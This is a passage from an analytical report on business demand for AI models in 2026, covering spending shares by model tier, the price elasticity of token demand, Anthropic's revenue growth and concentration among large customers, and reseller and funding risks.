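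Kharazian's later figures measure spending instead of tokens. His frontier group received 69.5% of October spending, but it includes Opus and Sol as well as Fable and Astra, so that share doesn't measure demand for the top tier. The newest models in the group that month ranged in price from $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol to $10 for Astra and Fable 5.1. A company that moved all its work from Astra to GPT-6 Sol would cut its bill by 80% if its token use stayed the same, and its spending would still count toward the frontier group.

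In July, Fable accounted for only about 13% of what businesses spent on Opus, Fable and Sol combined. If the top tier had held the same proportion of the larger group in October, when that group received 69.5% of all spending, the top tier would have received about 9% of the total. This is a rough estimate, because Astra's arrival could have raised the top tier's share considerably. But even if that share had doubled, most of the 69.5% would still have gone to Opus and Sol.

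Anthropic's share of token spending on Ramp rose from 51.3% in the week ending September 25 to 60.5% in the week ending October 23, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Anthropic's main release in those weeks was Opus 5.5, one step below its top tier, and OpenAI had just halved the prices of its smaller models. OpenAI's share of tokens fell by only three percentage points, so lower prices probably explain much of the fall in its share of spending. Comparing two single weeks may also exaggerate the shift. For October as a whole, Kharazian found that token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, which doesn't look like a large shift from one to the other.

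Tunguz predicted in August that each new state-of-the-art model would gain less share than the one before. Fable 5 fits the prediction, but it is unclear whether Astra does, because the figure for Astra also includes Opus and Sol. The cheaper Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November, after the period these figures cover, so testing the prediction further will require separate figures for business spending on those models.

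### Where the rest of the work went

Among Ramp's customers, most of the money that didn't go to Fable went to Anthropic's other large models. In the July table, the five versions of Opus account for nearly two-thirds of the spending on named models. Three versions of Sonnet, the next size down, make up about a fifth, and Haiku 4.5, the cheapest, less than 2%. Token use was growing fastest in the lower tiers. Ramp's September letter attributes the increase in volume to standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and the Sonnet series.

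Vercel found a similar shift toward cheaper models, though not in every company. The average price that its customers paid per token fell 13.6% in July, entirely because they changed which models they used. But while a quarter of the teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, another quarter paid at least 20% more. Most of the teams that cut had been paying well above the average, and most of those whose costs rose had been paying less. So some teams were discovering that they had been using an expensive model for easy work, and others that they had work their cheap models couldn't do.

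Open-weight models gained far more volume than revenue. On Vercel's gateway, their share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, but they accounted for only 8.6% of spending in July. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% to about a quarter, mostly taken from Google, whose share fell from nearly 40% to 11%. The largest change was in personal assistants for consumers. Even in coding, where DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Vercel concludes that buyers first choose the level of ability a task needs and then compare prices within that level, so DeepSeek and Opus were never competing for the same work.

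Two newer Chinese models may be a greater threat to the American labs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 are open-weight models built for long agent tasks, and customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. The two companies accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July. The four largest frontier labs took 89% of spending that month, after taking at least 93% in each of the previous seven months. Google again accounted for most of the decline. Anthropic kept 65%, so these models had not yet taken much spending from the company with the most expensive range.

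Ramp's customers used open-weight models much less. In August, 6.4% of the firms that paid for AI used platforms that sell access to them, and Ramp thinks the share using open-weight models is lower because the platforms also sell closed models. In the week ending October 23, DeepSeek supplied 0.2% of the tokens in Ramp's token-management sample. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* argues that the growth of Chinese models in business "may be overrated", though it also says their appeal suggests that many companies are sensitive to the cost of frontier AI.

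OpenRouter's traffic looks very different. In the September week, seven of its ten most used models came from Chinese developers, and those seven processed 72% of the top ten's tokens. OpenRouter serves millions of developers, many of them presumably individuals or outside the United States, and makes it easy to try a new model. Its traffic is useful for seeing what people use when price matters most to them, but it is a poor guide to what American companies buy.

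The Republican chairs of two House committees took the trend more seriously than Ramp did. On November 20, they published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

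The chairs' findings and Ramp's low numbers can both be right. If a company moves a third of its tokens to an open-weight model that costs a seventh as much per token, more than 90% of its AI spending will still go to the old model. If it runs the open-weight model on its own machines, it buys no tokens for that work, and the use may never show up as AI spending. Payment records therefore probably understate how much work has moved to open-weight models, although they show fairly well how little of the labs' revenue has moved with it.

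The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. If Congress followed that advice, companies doing such work would lose some of their cheapest alternatives to Anthropic and OpenAI, at least until American open models could replace them.

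## Whether usage grows faster than prices fall

Businesses bought far more tokens in 2026 and paid less for each one. The labs earn more only if usage grows faster than prices fall. If it grows more slowly, the market shrinks in dollars. In October the two changes almost cancelled out among Ramp's customers, whose AI spending rose by 1.65% while the average price of a token fell by 21%.

### What a price cut does to revenue

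The price elasticity of demand, or the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price, is negative because people buy less when the price rises, but economists often drop the minus sign. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, then

quantity = *k* × price^(−*e*)

revenue = price × quantity = *k* × price^(1 − *e*)

where *k* is the quantity customers would buy at a price of $1. When *e* is greater than 1, a lower price brings in more revenue. When it is less than 1, a lower price brings in less. Halving the price has these effects:

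| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | No change |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

Price cuts are less likely to raise profit than revenue, because serving the extra tokens costs money. At an elasticity of 1, a lab that halves its price serves twice as many tokens for the same revenue.

A single lab usually faces a higher elasticity of demand than the market as a whole, because it can win customers from its rivals. Suppose one lab's elasticity is 2 and the market's is 0.5. If the lab cuts its price by 20% and no other lab follows, it sells 56% more tokens and its revenue rises 25%. If every lab makes the same cut, each sells only 12% more tokens and its revenue falls 11%. Each lab still has a reason to cut, because it would lose customers if it kept its price while its rivals lowered theirs.

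OpenAI may have been in this position in July, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) points to OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. After the cut, OpenAI had to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue from the model, but it might have lost many of Luna's customers if it had kept the old price.

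### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose sharply after Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a given job. Many people expect AI usage to grow in the same way as prices fall. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from Silicon Data. Torsten Slok of Apollo called this "Jevons paradox in action". By October, Slok was the prominent skeptic of unlimited demand described earlier.

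Usage rises after a price cut at any elasticity above zero, so rising usage, though often cited as proof, doesn't show that usage is growing faster than prices are falling. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter condition, based on spending. In a competitive market, the price equals the cost of supply, *c*, so customers spend *c* × *D*(*c*), where *D*(*c*) is the quantity they buy at that price. This spending also measures the resources used to serve them. When *c* falls, spending and resource use rise only if the elasticity is greater than 1.

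Frontier labs don't sell at cost, so their revenue and their use of computing power can move in opposite directions. If a lab cuts its price by accepting a thinner margin and usage rises, it needs more chips to serve the extra tokens, even if its revenue falls. Chip makers could then profit from a rise in usage that costs the labs money.

The elasticity also depends on a task's other costs. Suppose a task takes $2 of tokens and $10 of human checking, and demand for such tasks is very sensitive to their total cost, with an elasticity of 3. Halving the token price lowers the total from $12 to $11. Customers do 30% more tasks but spend 35% less on tokens. If software did the checking for free, the same price cut would halve the cost of the task, customers would do eight times as many, and token spending would quadruple. The Jevons argument is therefore much stronger for work like code with good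 automated tests than for work that a person has to check.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which considers AI systems that evaluate other work, lists further reasons why cheaper AI might not lead to much more use. An organization may have few unmet needs, extra uses may be worth little, and legal or professional rules may limit automation. The rebound in use can also be partial, with routine evaluations becoming abundant while difficult ones stay scarce. In that case, lower prices would increase use of the cheapest models the most.

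### The October figures

Ramp's numbers for October seem to put the elasticity just above the threshold. Kharazian reported that AI spending rose by 1.65% from September and that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% over the last month. Dividing one by the other gives the change in tokens:

1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.287

Businesses therefore bought about 29% more tokens. For changes this large, economists normally calculate elasticity from logarithms, so that the result does not depend on which month is the base:

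ln(1.287) / ln(0.79) = 0.252 / (−0.236) = −1.07

This restates that spending rose slightly. The calculation gives a figure greater than 1 in any month when prices fall and spending rises, whatever caused the rise.

Demand was growing for reasons other than price. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* put the growth in businesses' average monthly token spending at 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month. Growth had slowed a great deal by the autumn, but even modest underlying growth changes the answer:

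| Growth in tokens without a price cut | Elasticity implied by the October figures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.07 |
| 5% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.30 |

OpenRouter's data show how misleading the simple method can be. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, report that the platform's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, an average of 35% a month. The average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year. Most of the growth must have come from new customers, better models and agents, because attributing all of it to lower prices would imply a price elasticity of about 19.

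Buyers also changed models, which lowers the average price even if no seller cuts prices. Suppose every business had kept its September use unchanged and added 29% more tokens at about 4 cents per million, roughly one-seventeenth of the 68-cent average Ramp measured early that month. Spending would have risen by 1.65% and the average price would have fallen by 21%, as Ramp measured, without any response to a price cut. That price is plausible, since the 19-step agent task from the first section would have averaged 6 cents per million tokens on GPT-5.6 Luna after the July cut, and GPT-6 Luna is cheaper still. Customer-service teams, which can often use small models, did increase their share of spending that autumn.

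The spending total may include subscriptions, which don't buy a countable number of tokens. Kharazian's figures for token spending alone, up 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, still imply apparent elasticities above 1 (1.09 and 1.02) if each company's average price also fell by 21%. A mismatch between samples could matter more than the subscriptions, because Ramp can count tokens only for the smaller group of customers whose usage records it imports. If that group's spending had fallen by 3% while the total rose, its elasticity would be 0.87.

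Customers' slow adjustment biases the estimate in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a change in the alternatives, so a single month of data would capture less than half of the response to a price cut.

Fixed budgets could also explain an elasticity so close to 1. A company that sets its AI budget in dollars and spends all of it has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it buys 27% more tokens when the price falls by 21%. Some companies had reason to set firmer limits. Ramp notes that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, questioned whether the spending was worth it. If budgets explain the flat spending, revenue will grow when companies raise their budgets, and a further price cut alone will not make that happen sooner.

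### What demand studies find

To measure the effect of price alone, economists need cases where the price differs and the product does not. Demirer and colleagues found such cases among open-weight models, which many companies host and sell at different prices. If one host charges less than another for the same model on the same day, the model's ability can't explain why it gets more traffic. They analyzed 32,539 daily observations of hosts and models on OpenRouter, allowing for each host's speed, delay and maximum prompt length. Their estimate depends heavily on what they compared:

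| Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All models on the same day | 0.55 |
| Hosts of the same model, allowing for changes from day to day | 1.08 |
| Hosts of the same model on the same day, allowing for each host's lasting advantages | 1.11 |

The first estimate is too low, because better models cost more and attract more use. The third is the most credible, though its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. It also covers only a single host. When a host cuts its price, some of its new traffic comes from other hosts of the same model and some from other models, and neither adds to total usage. The market's elasticity must therefore be smaller, and the economists conclude that their results are evidence against the Jevons argument in the short run.

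The OpenRouter estimate leaves open the possibility that usage might grow faster than prices fall over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response to price doesn't come from customers' decisions. The estimate covers only open-weight models, and customers who pay for Claude Fable may care less about price than customers who shop among hosts for DeepSeek.

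*State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, found a much lower elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Across models, a 10% lower average cost went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this compares different models, as in the first row of the table, without adjusting for quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had about 1.5 times the use, which doesn't mean that Google could have sold more by raising its price.

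Aubakirova and colleagues see some evidence of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models, which developers built into many products, though they say they did not try to analyze cause and effect. Demirer and colleagues noticed something similar when they tracked usage around new model releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its traffic almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total use. They had no control group for either release, so other events in the same weeks could have contributed.

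The newest estimates, which Zhang and colleagues published on December 2, include closed models. They compared 261 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to May 2026, adjusting for benchmark scores, speed and developer, and found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version. They suspect this is too low. A seller facing an elasticity of 0.7 could raise its price, lose some customers and still earn more revenue at a lower cost, so it would be strange for labs to leave prices where they are.

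They also estimated elasticity from changes in a model's own list price, which gave about 0.87 with a wide margin of error. In another estimate, they worked backward from profit margins. A seller that sets its price to maximize profit keeps a gross margin of roughly 1/*e*, so the 73% margin they observed implies an elasticity of about 1.4, or nearly 1.9 if the lab also considers sales of its other models. They conclude that the true value is between 0.7 and 2, and that nobody has run the price experiment needed to determine it. Like the estimate for hosts, these figures include customers won from rivals, so they are probably higher than the elasticity of the whole market.

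The same study found that ability matters much more than price. Halving a model's price would raise its share of tokens by about 60% on the 0.7 estimate, while a lead in ability equal to about a year of frontier progress would multiply its share by 15. Newer models from rivals accounted for about four-fifths of the share that a frontier model lost in its first year, and price changes accounted for almost none. This supports the growth and ladder views' claim that customers move to better models. It also suggests that a lab will struggle to keep customers by cutting the price of an old model.

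Evidence from older markets for computing power is mixed. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud computing service in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent study of cloud computing. The drop might mean customers become less responsive to price as a market matures, but the two studies measured different things.

### How fast effective prices are falling

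There is no single price of a token. Several organizations publish averages of what customers pay, and Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, cautions that none of them covers all activity. The main measures, per million tokens, are:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp's customers, all models | March to early September 2026 | $1.15 to $0.68 (−41%) |
| Ramp's customers, all models | October 2026 | −21% |
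| Ornn's index for Anthropic | Mid-September to October 2026 | Over $1.70 to $0.83 (at least −51%) |
| OpenRouter, average price paid | February 2024 to October 2026 | −17% a year |
| OpenRouter, adjusted for ability | February 2024 to October 2026 | −71% a year |

Fortune published Ramp's March and September figures, and the two OpenRouter rates are from Zhang and colleagues. The gap between those two rates shows that customers spent most of the saving from falling prices on better models. Had they kept buying the same quality, their average price would have fallen by 71% a year. Demirer and colleagues saw the same pattern on OpenRouter, where the average price of input stayed close to $1 throughout 2025. Ramp's figures suggest that its customers spent less of the saving on better models in 2026, and the fall in their average price is harder for the labs to absorb.

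许 reports figures from Ornn, which tracks what customers actually pay. Ornn's index for Anthropic fell by half in about a month, to its lowest level since the index began in June. Its index for OpenAI stood at $0.45. Much of the drop at Anthropic probably came from Opus 5.5, which has cheaper cached input and was on sale by early October, rather than from a collapse in demand. On the 19-step agent task, moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 lowers the average price from $1.42 to $0.96 per million tokens, or 32%. For the engineer whose ten weeks of coding consisted mostly of cached reads, the price would fall by more than 40%. Greater use of small models or larger discounts could account for the rest of the index's drop.

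Usage on developer platforms has grown much faster than prices have fallen. According to 许, a Goldman Sachs report of September 25 used data from OpenRouter and a source called Anera to estimate that demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December 2025. The average price would have had to fall by 94% to offset that growth. Goldman warned that demand must keep growing faster than prices fall to support continued investment in computing power.

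Goldman also found that demand for high-margin frontier models had grown half as fast as the total. If that means frontier demand grew ninefold, its share of tokens halved. If it means frontier demand grew at half the monthly rate, it rose about fourfold and its share fell by three-quarters. Either way, use of frontier models rose steeply in nine months, but most of the new volume went to models that earn the labs much less per token.

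### Flat spending and fast-growing revenue

Two records of third-quarter spending seem to contradict each other. Kharazian described growth in token spending by Ramp's customers in August and September as almost zero, according to 许, and early October was only 1.5% above the August peak. Yet Nolan (2026), citing Anthropic's amended prospectus, reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third.

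Most of the contradiction disappears once the quarters are split into months. Anthropic's July revenue, $65 billion at an annual rate, was about $5.4 billion for the month. Subtracting this from the quarter's total leaves the other two months:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue per month |
|---|---|
| April to June, average | $3.9 billion |
| July | $5.4 billion |
| August and September, average | $5.7 to $5.8 billion |

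July revenue was already 40% above the second-quarter average, and revenue then grew by only about 3% to 5% a month. The large quarterly increase therefore mainly reflects growth in the spring and early summer, before spending on Ramp leveled off. If Anthropic calculated its annual rate from the last days of July instead of the whole month, the later growth would have been somewhat faster.

The remaining gap could come from differences in what the figures cover. Ramp's data cover only American businesses, while Anthropic also sells to consumers and to companies abroad. Businesses can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and those payments may not be counted as spending on Anthropic. The total for Ramp's customers also includes spending on OpenAI, so Anthropic could have grown partly by taking business from OpenAI, though the October figures show no sign of this.

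Ramp also revises its figures. If its newest months usually start too low, as July did for the heaviest spenders, its first reports understate growth, and comparing first estimates with later ones overstates it. Ramp first put the median firm's July spending at $11.95 per employee, and the October figure was $16.32, 37% higher. Some of that increase is probably revision, but it suggests that ordinary firms were still increasing their small budgets.

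Broader estimates are consistent with rapid growth over the year but can't show whether growth stalled in August. Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026.

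The prospectus also gives a rare direct measure of what lower prices cost a lab. Anthropic said that contractual discounts, and price reductions that came with new model versions, lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. Higher usage added roughly $6 billion, so lower prices offset about a tenth of the gain. The price reductions can't have caused much of the growth in usage. If they had caused all of it, the elasticity would be about 12, far above any published estimate.

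The $600 million probably understates the pressure on prices. By Anthropic's description, it covers cuts and discounts but not the effect of customers moving to a cheaper Claude model, which also lowers the average price. The quarter also ended before most of Anthropic's autumn cuts, so the fourth quarter will be a harder test of whether usage grows faster than prices fall. If Anthropic's average price is 40% lower than in the third quarter, its customers will have to use 67% more tokens for its revenue to stay the same.

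## Which businesses pay for heavy use

Much of that extra use would have to come from a small number of companies. In October 2026, according to Kharazian, the top 1% of Ramp's firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI. The top 10% spent $801 and the median firm $16.32. At those rates, a heavy spender with 100 employees pays about $1 million a month, as much as 625 typical firms of the same size combined.

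The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* gives Ramp's figures for early summer. Every tier has spent more since then:

| Monthly AI spending per employee | Early summer 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,500 | $10,200 | +36% |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | +31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | +43% |

The median firm's spending grew slightly faster than the rest, but at that pace it would need about four years to reach what the top 10% spend now. On the growth view, heavy spending will spread from technology companies to the rest of the economy, but there is little sign of that here. Kharazian says AI spending is "failing to proliferate" outside technology, finance and technical services. He also thinks most firms that will pay for AI already do, according to 许, so growth will have to come from those firms using it more.

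Spending per employee can include the tokens a firm buys to serve its customers. A start-up that builds a model into its product may have only a few dozen staff, so dividing its token bill by headcount gives a high figure. Some of the $10,200 probably pays for work that goes to customers without any employee seeing it.

The top tier's spending also swings from month to month. Revised figures quoted by SaaStr show that it fell 13% in August from July's $9,873, then recovered most of the loss in September. Ramp suggested that the drop came from engineers' summer holidays, lower prices and company rules that steer employees to cheaper models. October spending was above July's, so it was too early to conclude that the heaviest spenders had peaked. Their spending rose 9% in October while the average price of a token fell 21%, so if they paid the average price, they bought about 38% more tokens.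 The 9% rise also implies that Ramp had lowered its September estimate from $9,568 to about $9,360, so its revisions don't always go up.

### How much revenue comes from the top 1%

Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 许, the data company YipitData found a much lower share for Anthropic, whose top 1% of customers accounted for 46% of revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. The two estimates may count different customers and use different revenue totals.

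Anthropic's prospectus shows how much of its revenue comes from large customers. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 of the large customers each brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million.

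If all 40 million customers count, the top 1% is 400,000 customers. They include all the large customers, so they account for at least 74% of revenue.

The top 1% is a smaller group if only businesses are counted. Anthropic (2025) reported over 300,000 business customers in September 2025, and 1% of 300,000 is 3,000. That group would include the 1,900 customers that each spent over $1 million and the 1,100 next largest. The other 8,900 large customers each spent between $100,000 and $1 million, or $0.9 billion to $8.9 billion in total. Subtracting that from the $26.1 billion total for all large customers leaves $17.2 billion to $25.2 billion for the top 3,000.

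| Customers counted | Size of the top 1% | Share supplied by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 million | 400,000 | At least 74% of all revenue |
| 300,000 businesses | 3,000 | 49% to 71% of all revenue |
| 300,000 businesses | 3,000 | 61% to 89% of business revenue |

The last row uses Futurum Group's estimate, from *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, that businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Ramp's 80% is well within that row's range, and YipitData's 46% is just below the range in the row above. That gap of a few points could be explained if YipitData's sample missed one or two of the largest accounts. The count of 300,000 customers is also a year old, and with more customers the top 1% would be a larger group with a larger share.

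Ramp's own figure can be read in two ways. Kharazian attributes the 80% to 1% of businesses, which would be about 850 of the firms on Ramp. The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor* attributes it to 1% of the two labs' customers, which would be roughly 380 to 480 firms.

The trends are harder to reconcile than the levels. The AI Corner says Ramp's figure has stayed at 80% for three years, while YipitData's share nearly doubled in one. A shift from consumers to businesses could explain both only if businesses' share of Anthropic's sales rose from 31% to 58%, so that 80% of business revenue equaled first 25% and then 46% of all revenue. Futurum Group's estimate of businesses' share for spring 2026 was already well above 58%. Ramp and YipitData are probably tracking different sets of customers, and neither trend is safe to rely on.

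SaaStr concludes from Ramp's data that a few hundred companies produce most of the frontier labs' revenue. This is possible but unproven for Anthropic. By a similar calculation, its roughly 250 customers spending more than $10 million supplied between about a quarter and two-thirds of its revenue.

### Anthropic's largest accounts

Anthropic used to depend heavily on two customers. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, summarizes a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, according to which the two supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, calculates that each accounted for 12%, or about $550 million. 程 also cites an earlier report by The Information that the top two customers brought in about $1.2 billion when revenue was running at about $4 billion a year, which would be 30%.

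This dependence has lessened. Sacra reports that no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together supplied about 25%. The top five's share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Their spending rose from roughly $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half to $3.6 billion in the third quarter, but other customers' spending rose faster.

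The number of large customers also grew quickly. Futurum Group says customers spending over $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 by early April, and the prospectus reports over 1,900 at the end of September. The true growth was probably faster, because the earlier counts projected current spending over a full year, while the prospectus counts what customers spent in the previous 12 months. Hammond reported 6,000 customers above $100,000 in August, about half the number in the prospectus. Few customers could have passed that threshold in so short a time, so Anthropic may have used different dates or definitions for the two figures.

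Anthropic warns in the prospectus that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and could reduce their spending or stop. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than 11 weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate. Futurum Group reads the growth in million-dollar customers as evidence of "pricing power and genuine stickiness", but customers can spend that much without committing to continue.

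Anthropic may also lose some revenue by turning customers away. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) covers customers that Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Based on Sacra's figures for the first nine months of 2026, these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

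### What 900% retention means

Investors often judge a software company by its net revenue retention:

retention = what last year's customers spend now / what the same customers spent a year ago

Revenue retention excludes spending by new customers and counts a customer who leaves as zero. At 100%, increased spending by the remaining customers exactly offsets the revenue lost from those who left. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. The actual figure at the end of September was about 900%.

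Most of Anthropic's growth therefore came from customers it already had. Its revenue rose from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion a year later. If the 900% applied to those quarters, the old customers would have supplied $12.4 billion of the later quarter's revenue and new ones $4.5 billion.

Demand can be fragile even when retention is this high, because the figure combines all customers. Suppose a lab had ten customers a year ago, each spending $1 million. Eight have left, one still spends $1 million, and the last now spends $89 million. Retention is 900%, yet the lab has lost most of its customers and depends almost entirely on one.

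Retention also compares spending at only two points in time. A customer who spent $1 million last September, $12 million in July and $9 million this September has a retention of 900%, even though it has cut its spending by a quarter since July. If every customer held its spending at September's level, Anthropic's retention would fall from 900% to 100% within a year.

Anthropic's pricing makes it easy for a customer's spending to rise or fall sharply. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. A customer whose agents do ten times as much work pays roughly ten times as much without signing anything new, and its bill falls just as easily when they do less.

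### Coding first, then customer support

Kharazian's November letter was the first to break down AI spending by department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify. Customer support and related teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, and all other departments made up the remaining 15%. Coding suits agents well, partly because software can check much of the work.

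Spending is also uneven inside companies. According to SaaStr, Anthropic's prospectus shows that Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code averaged under $75 a month, while the top 5% of those who did spent roughly 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. A few programmers can therefore account for most of a company's bill, even when every employee has Claude.

The jump in customer support is striking, but the data are new and cover only four months. A few large firms launching chatbots could have caused it, and Kharazian says only that chatbots may be the reason. He notes that support teams' spending has grown much more slowly than engineers' did early in the year. Engineering spending has fallen from its summer high, even though engineers are using more tokens.

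Kharazian expects support to run on cheap models, so the labs may not earn much from it even if it becomes the next big market. GPT-6 Luna costs one-eightieth as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so a support department on Luna would have to use 80 times as many tokens as an engineering team on Astra to bring OpenAI the same revenue.

The labs also share this market with other sellers. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* found that the average contract with an AI company grew from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025, and projected $1 million for 2026. But the largest contracts were often with makers of customer-service agents and other specialized products, not with a model company. These sellers can charge a large fee, buy tokens from whichever lab is cheapest and keep the difference.

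### Start-ups and investors' money

Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies. In April, Ramp (2026) found that 80% of venture-backed businesses paid for AI, while VentureBeat put the figure for all businesses on Ramp at just over half. 许 reports that venture-backed start-ups spend $76 per employee per month, more than ten times as much as firms owned by private equity. That is less than a hundredth of what the top 1% spend, so the typical start-up is also a small customer.

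The heavy spenders rely on the same kind of funding, so many of them could cut back at once. Suppose ten customers each supply 5% of a lab's revenue, and each has a one-in-ten chance of halving its spending next year. If all ten did so, the lab would lose a quarter of its revenue. The chance of that is one in ten billion if their decisions are independent, but one in ten if they depend on a single funding market and always cut back together. Shared funding therefore makes a severe loss much more likely, even though the expected loss is 2.5% of revenue in both cases.

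A more serious charge is that investors' money goes round in a circle and only looks like demand. In 许's example, the investment firm Coatue joined Accel in leading Anysphere's $2.3 billion funding round in November 2025. Anysphere's payments for Claude tokens count as Anthropic's revenue. Three months later, Coatue co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, whose valuation depended partly on that revenue. Nvidia invested in both companies.

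The loop is real but too small to explain Anthropic's growth. If Anysphere had spent the whole $2.3 billion on Claude within a year, that would have been 6.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September. Other start-ups also spend investors' money on tokens, so the total is larger, but it would have to be many times the size of the Anysphere deal to account for most of Anthropic's sales.

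Anysphere also has paying customers. If a coding tool collects $80 from developers and their employers and spends $100 on tokens, investors cover only the remaining $20. Without investors, the tool would have to raise its prices by a quarter to cover its tokens, and some users would leave. The lab's revenue at risk is therefore more than the $20 subsidy and probably less than the full $100.

Circular money could have a larger effect on valuations. Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in the February round was about 42 times Sacra's figure for its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. At that multiple, an extra dollar of yearly spending on Claude adds $42 to the company's value on paper, so an investor who owned 2.4% of Anthropic would gain about a dollar on paper for each extra dollar a start-up spent per year. This is a reason for caution about revenue from companies that share investors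 with a lab, though it doesn't show that anyone bought tokens to raise a lab's valuation.

### Customers that resell tokens

According to 程, some investors guess that Cursor and GitHub Copilot were the two customers that provided a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, though neither is confirmed. If the guess is right, it partly weakens the circular-money argument, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft and doesn't need venture capital.

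Anthropic counts a coding tool as one customer, but many thousands of programmers may use it, so in that sense demand for Claude is broader than it looks from the customer figures. But the tool's maker can move all those programmers to another model with one decision. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both offer models from several companies. Sacra reports that Cursor has also built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

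Resellers have another reason to switch suppliers when a lab starts competing with them. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal. Anthropic also competes with Cursor through Claude Code. With each such product, Anthropic can gain direct users but lose a large customer.

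### Controlling the bill

Companies that buy software by the seat know in advance what they will pay. Ramp warned in April that usage-based charges are much harder to oversee, and that a jump in employees' use of Claude Code could leave the finance department with an unexpected bill. Some employers had made this worse by pressing staff to adopt AI, which led to "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. By May, according to VentureBeat, Ramp counted rising costs and per-token billing among the threats to Anthropic's lead with businesses.

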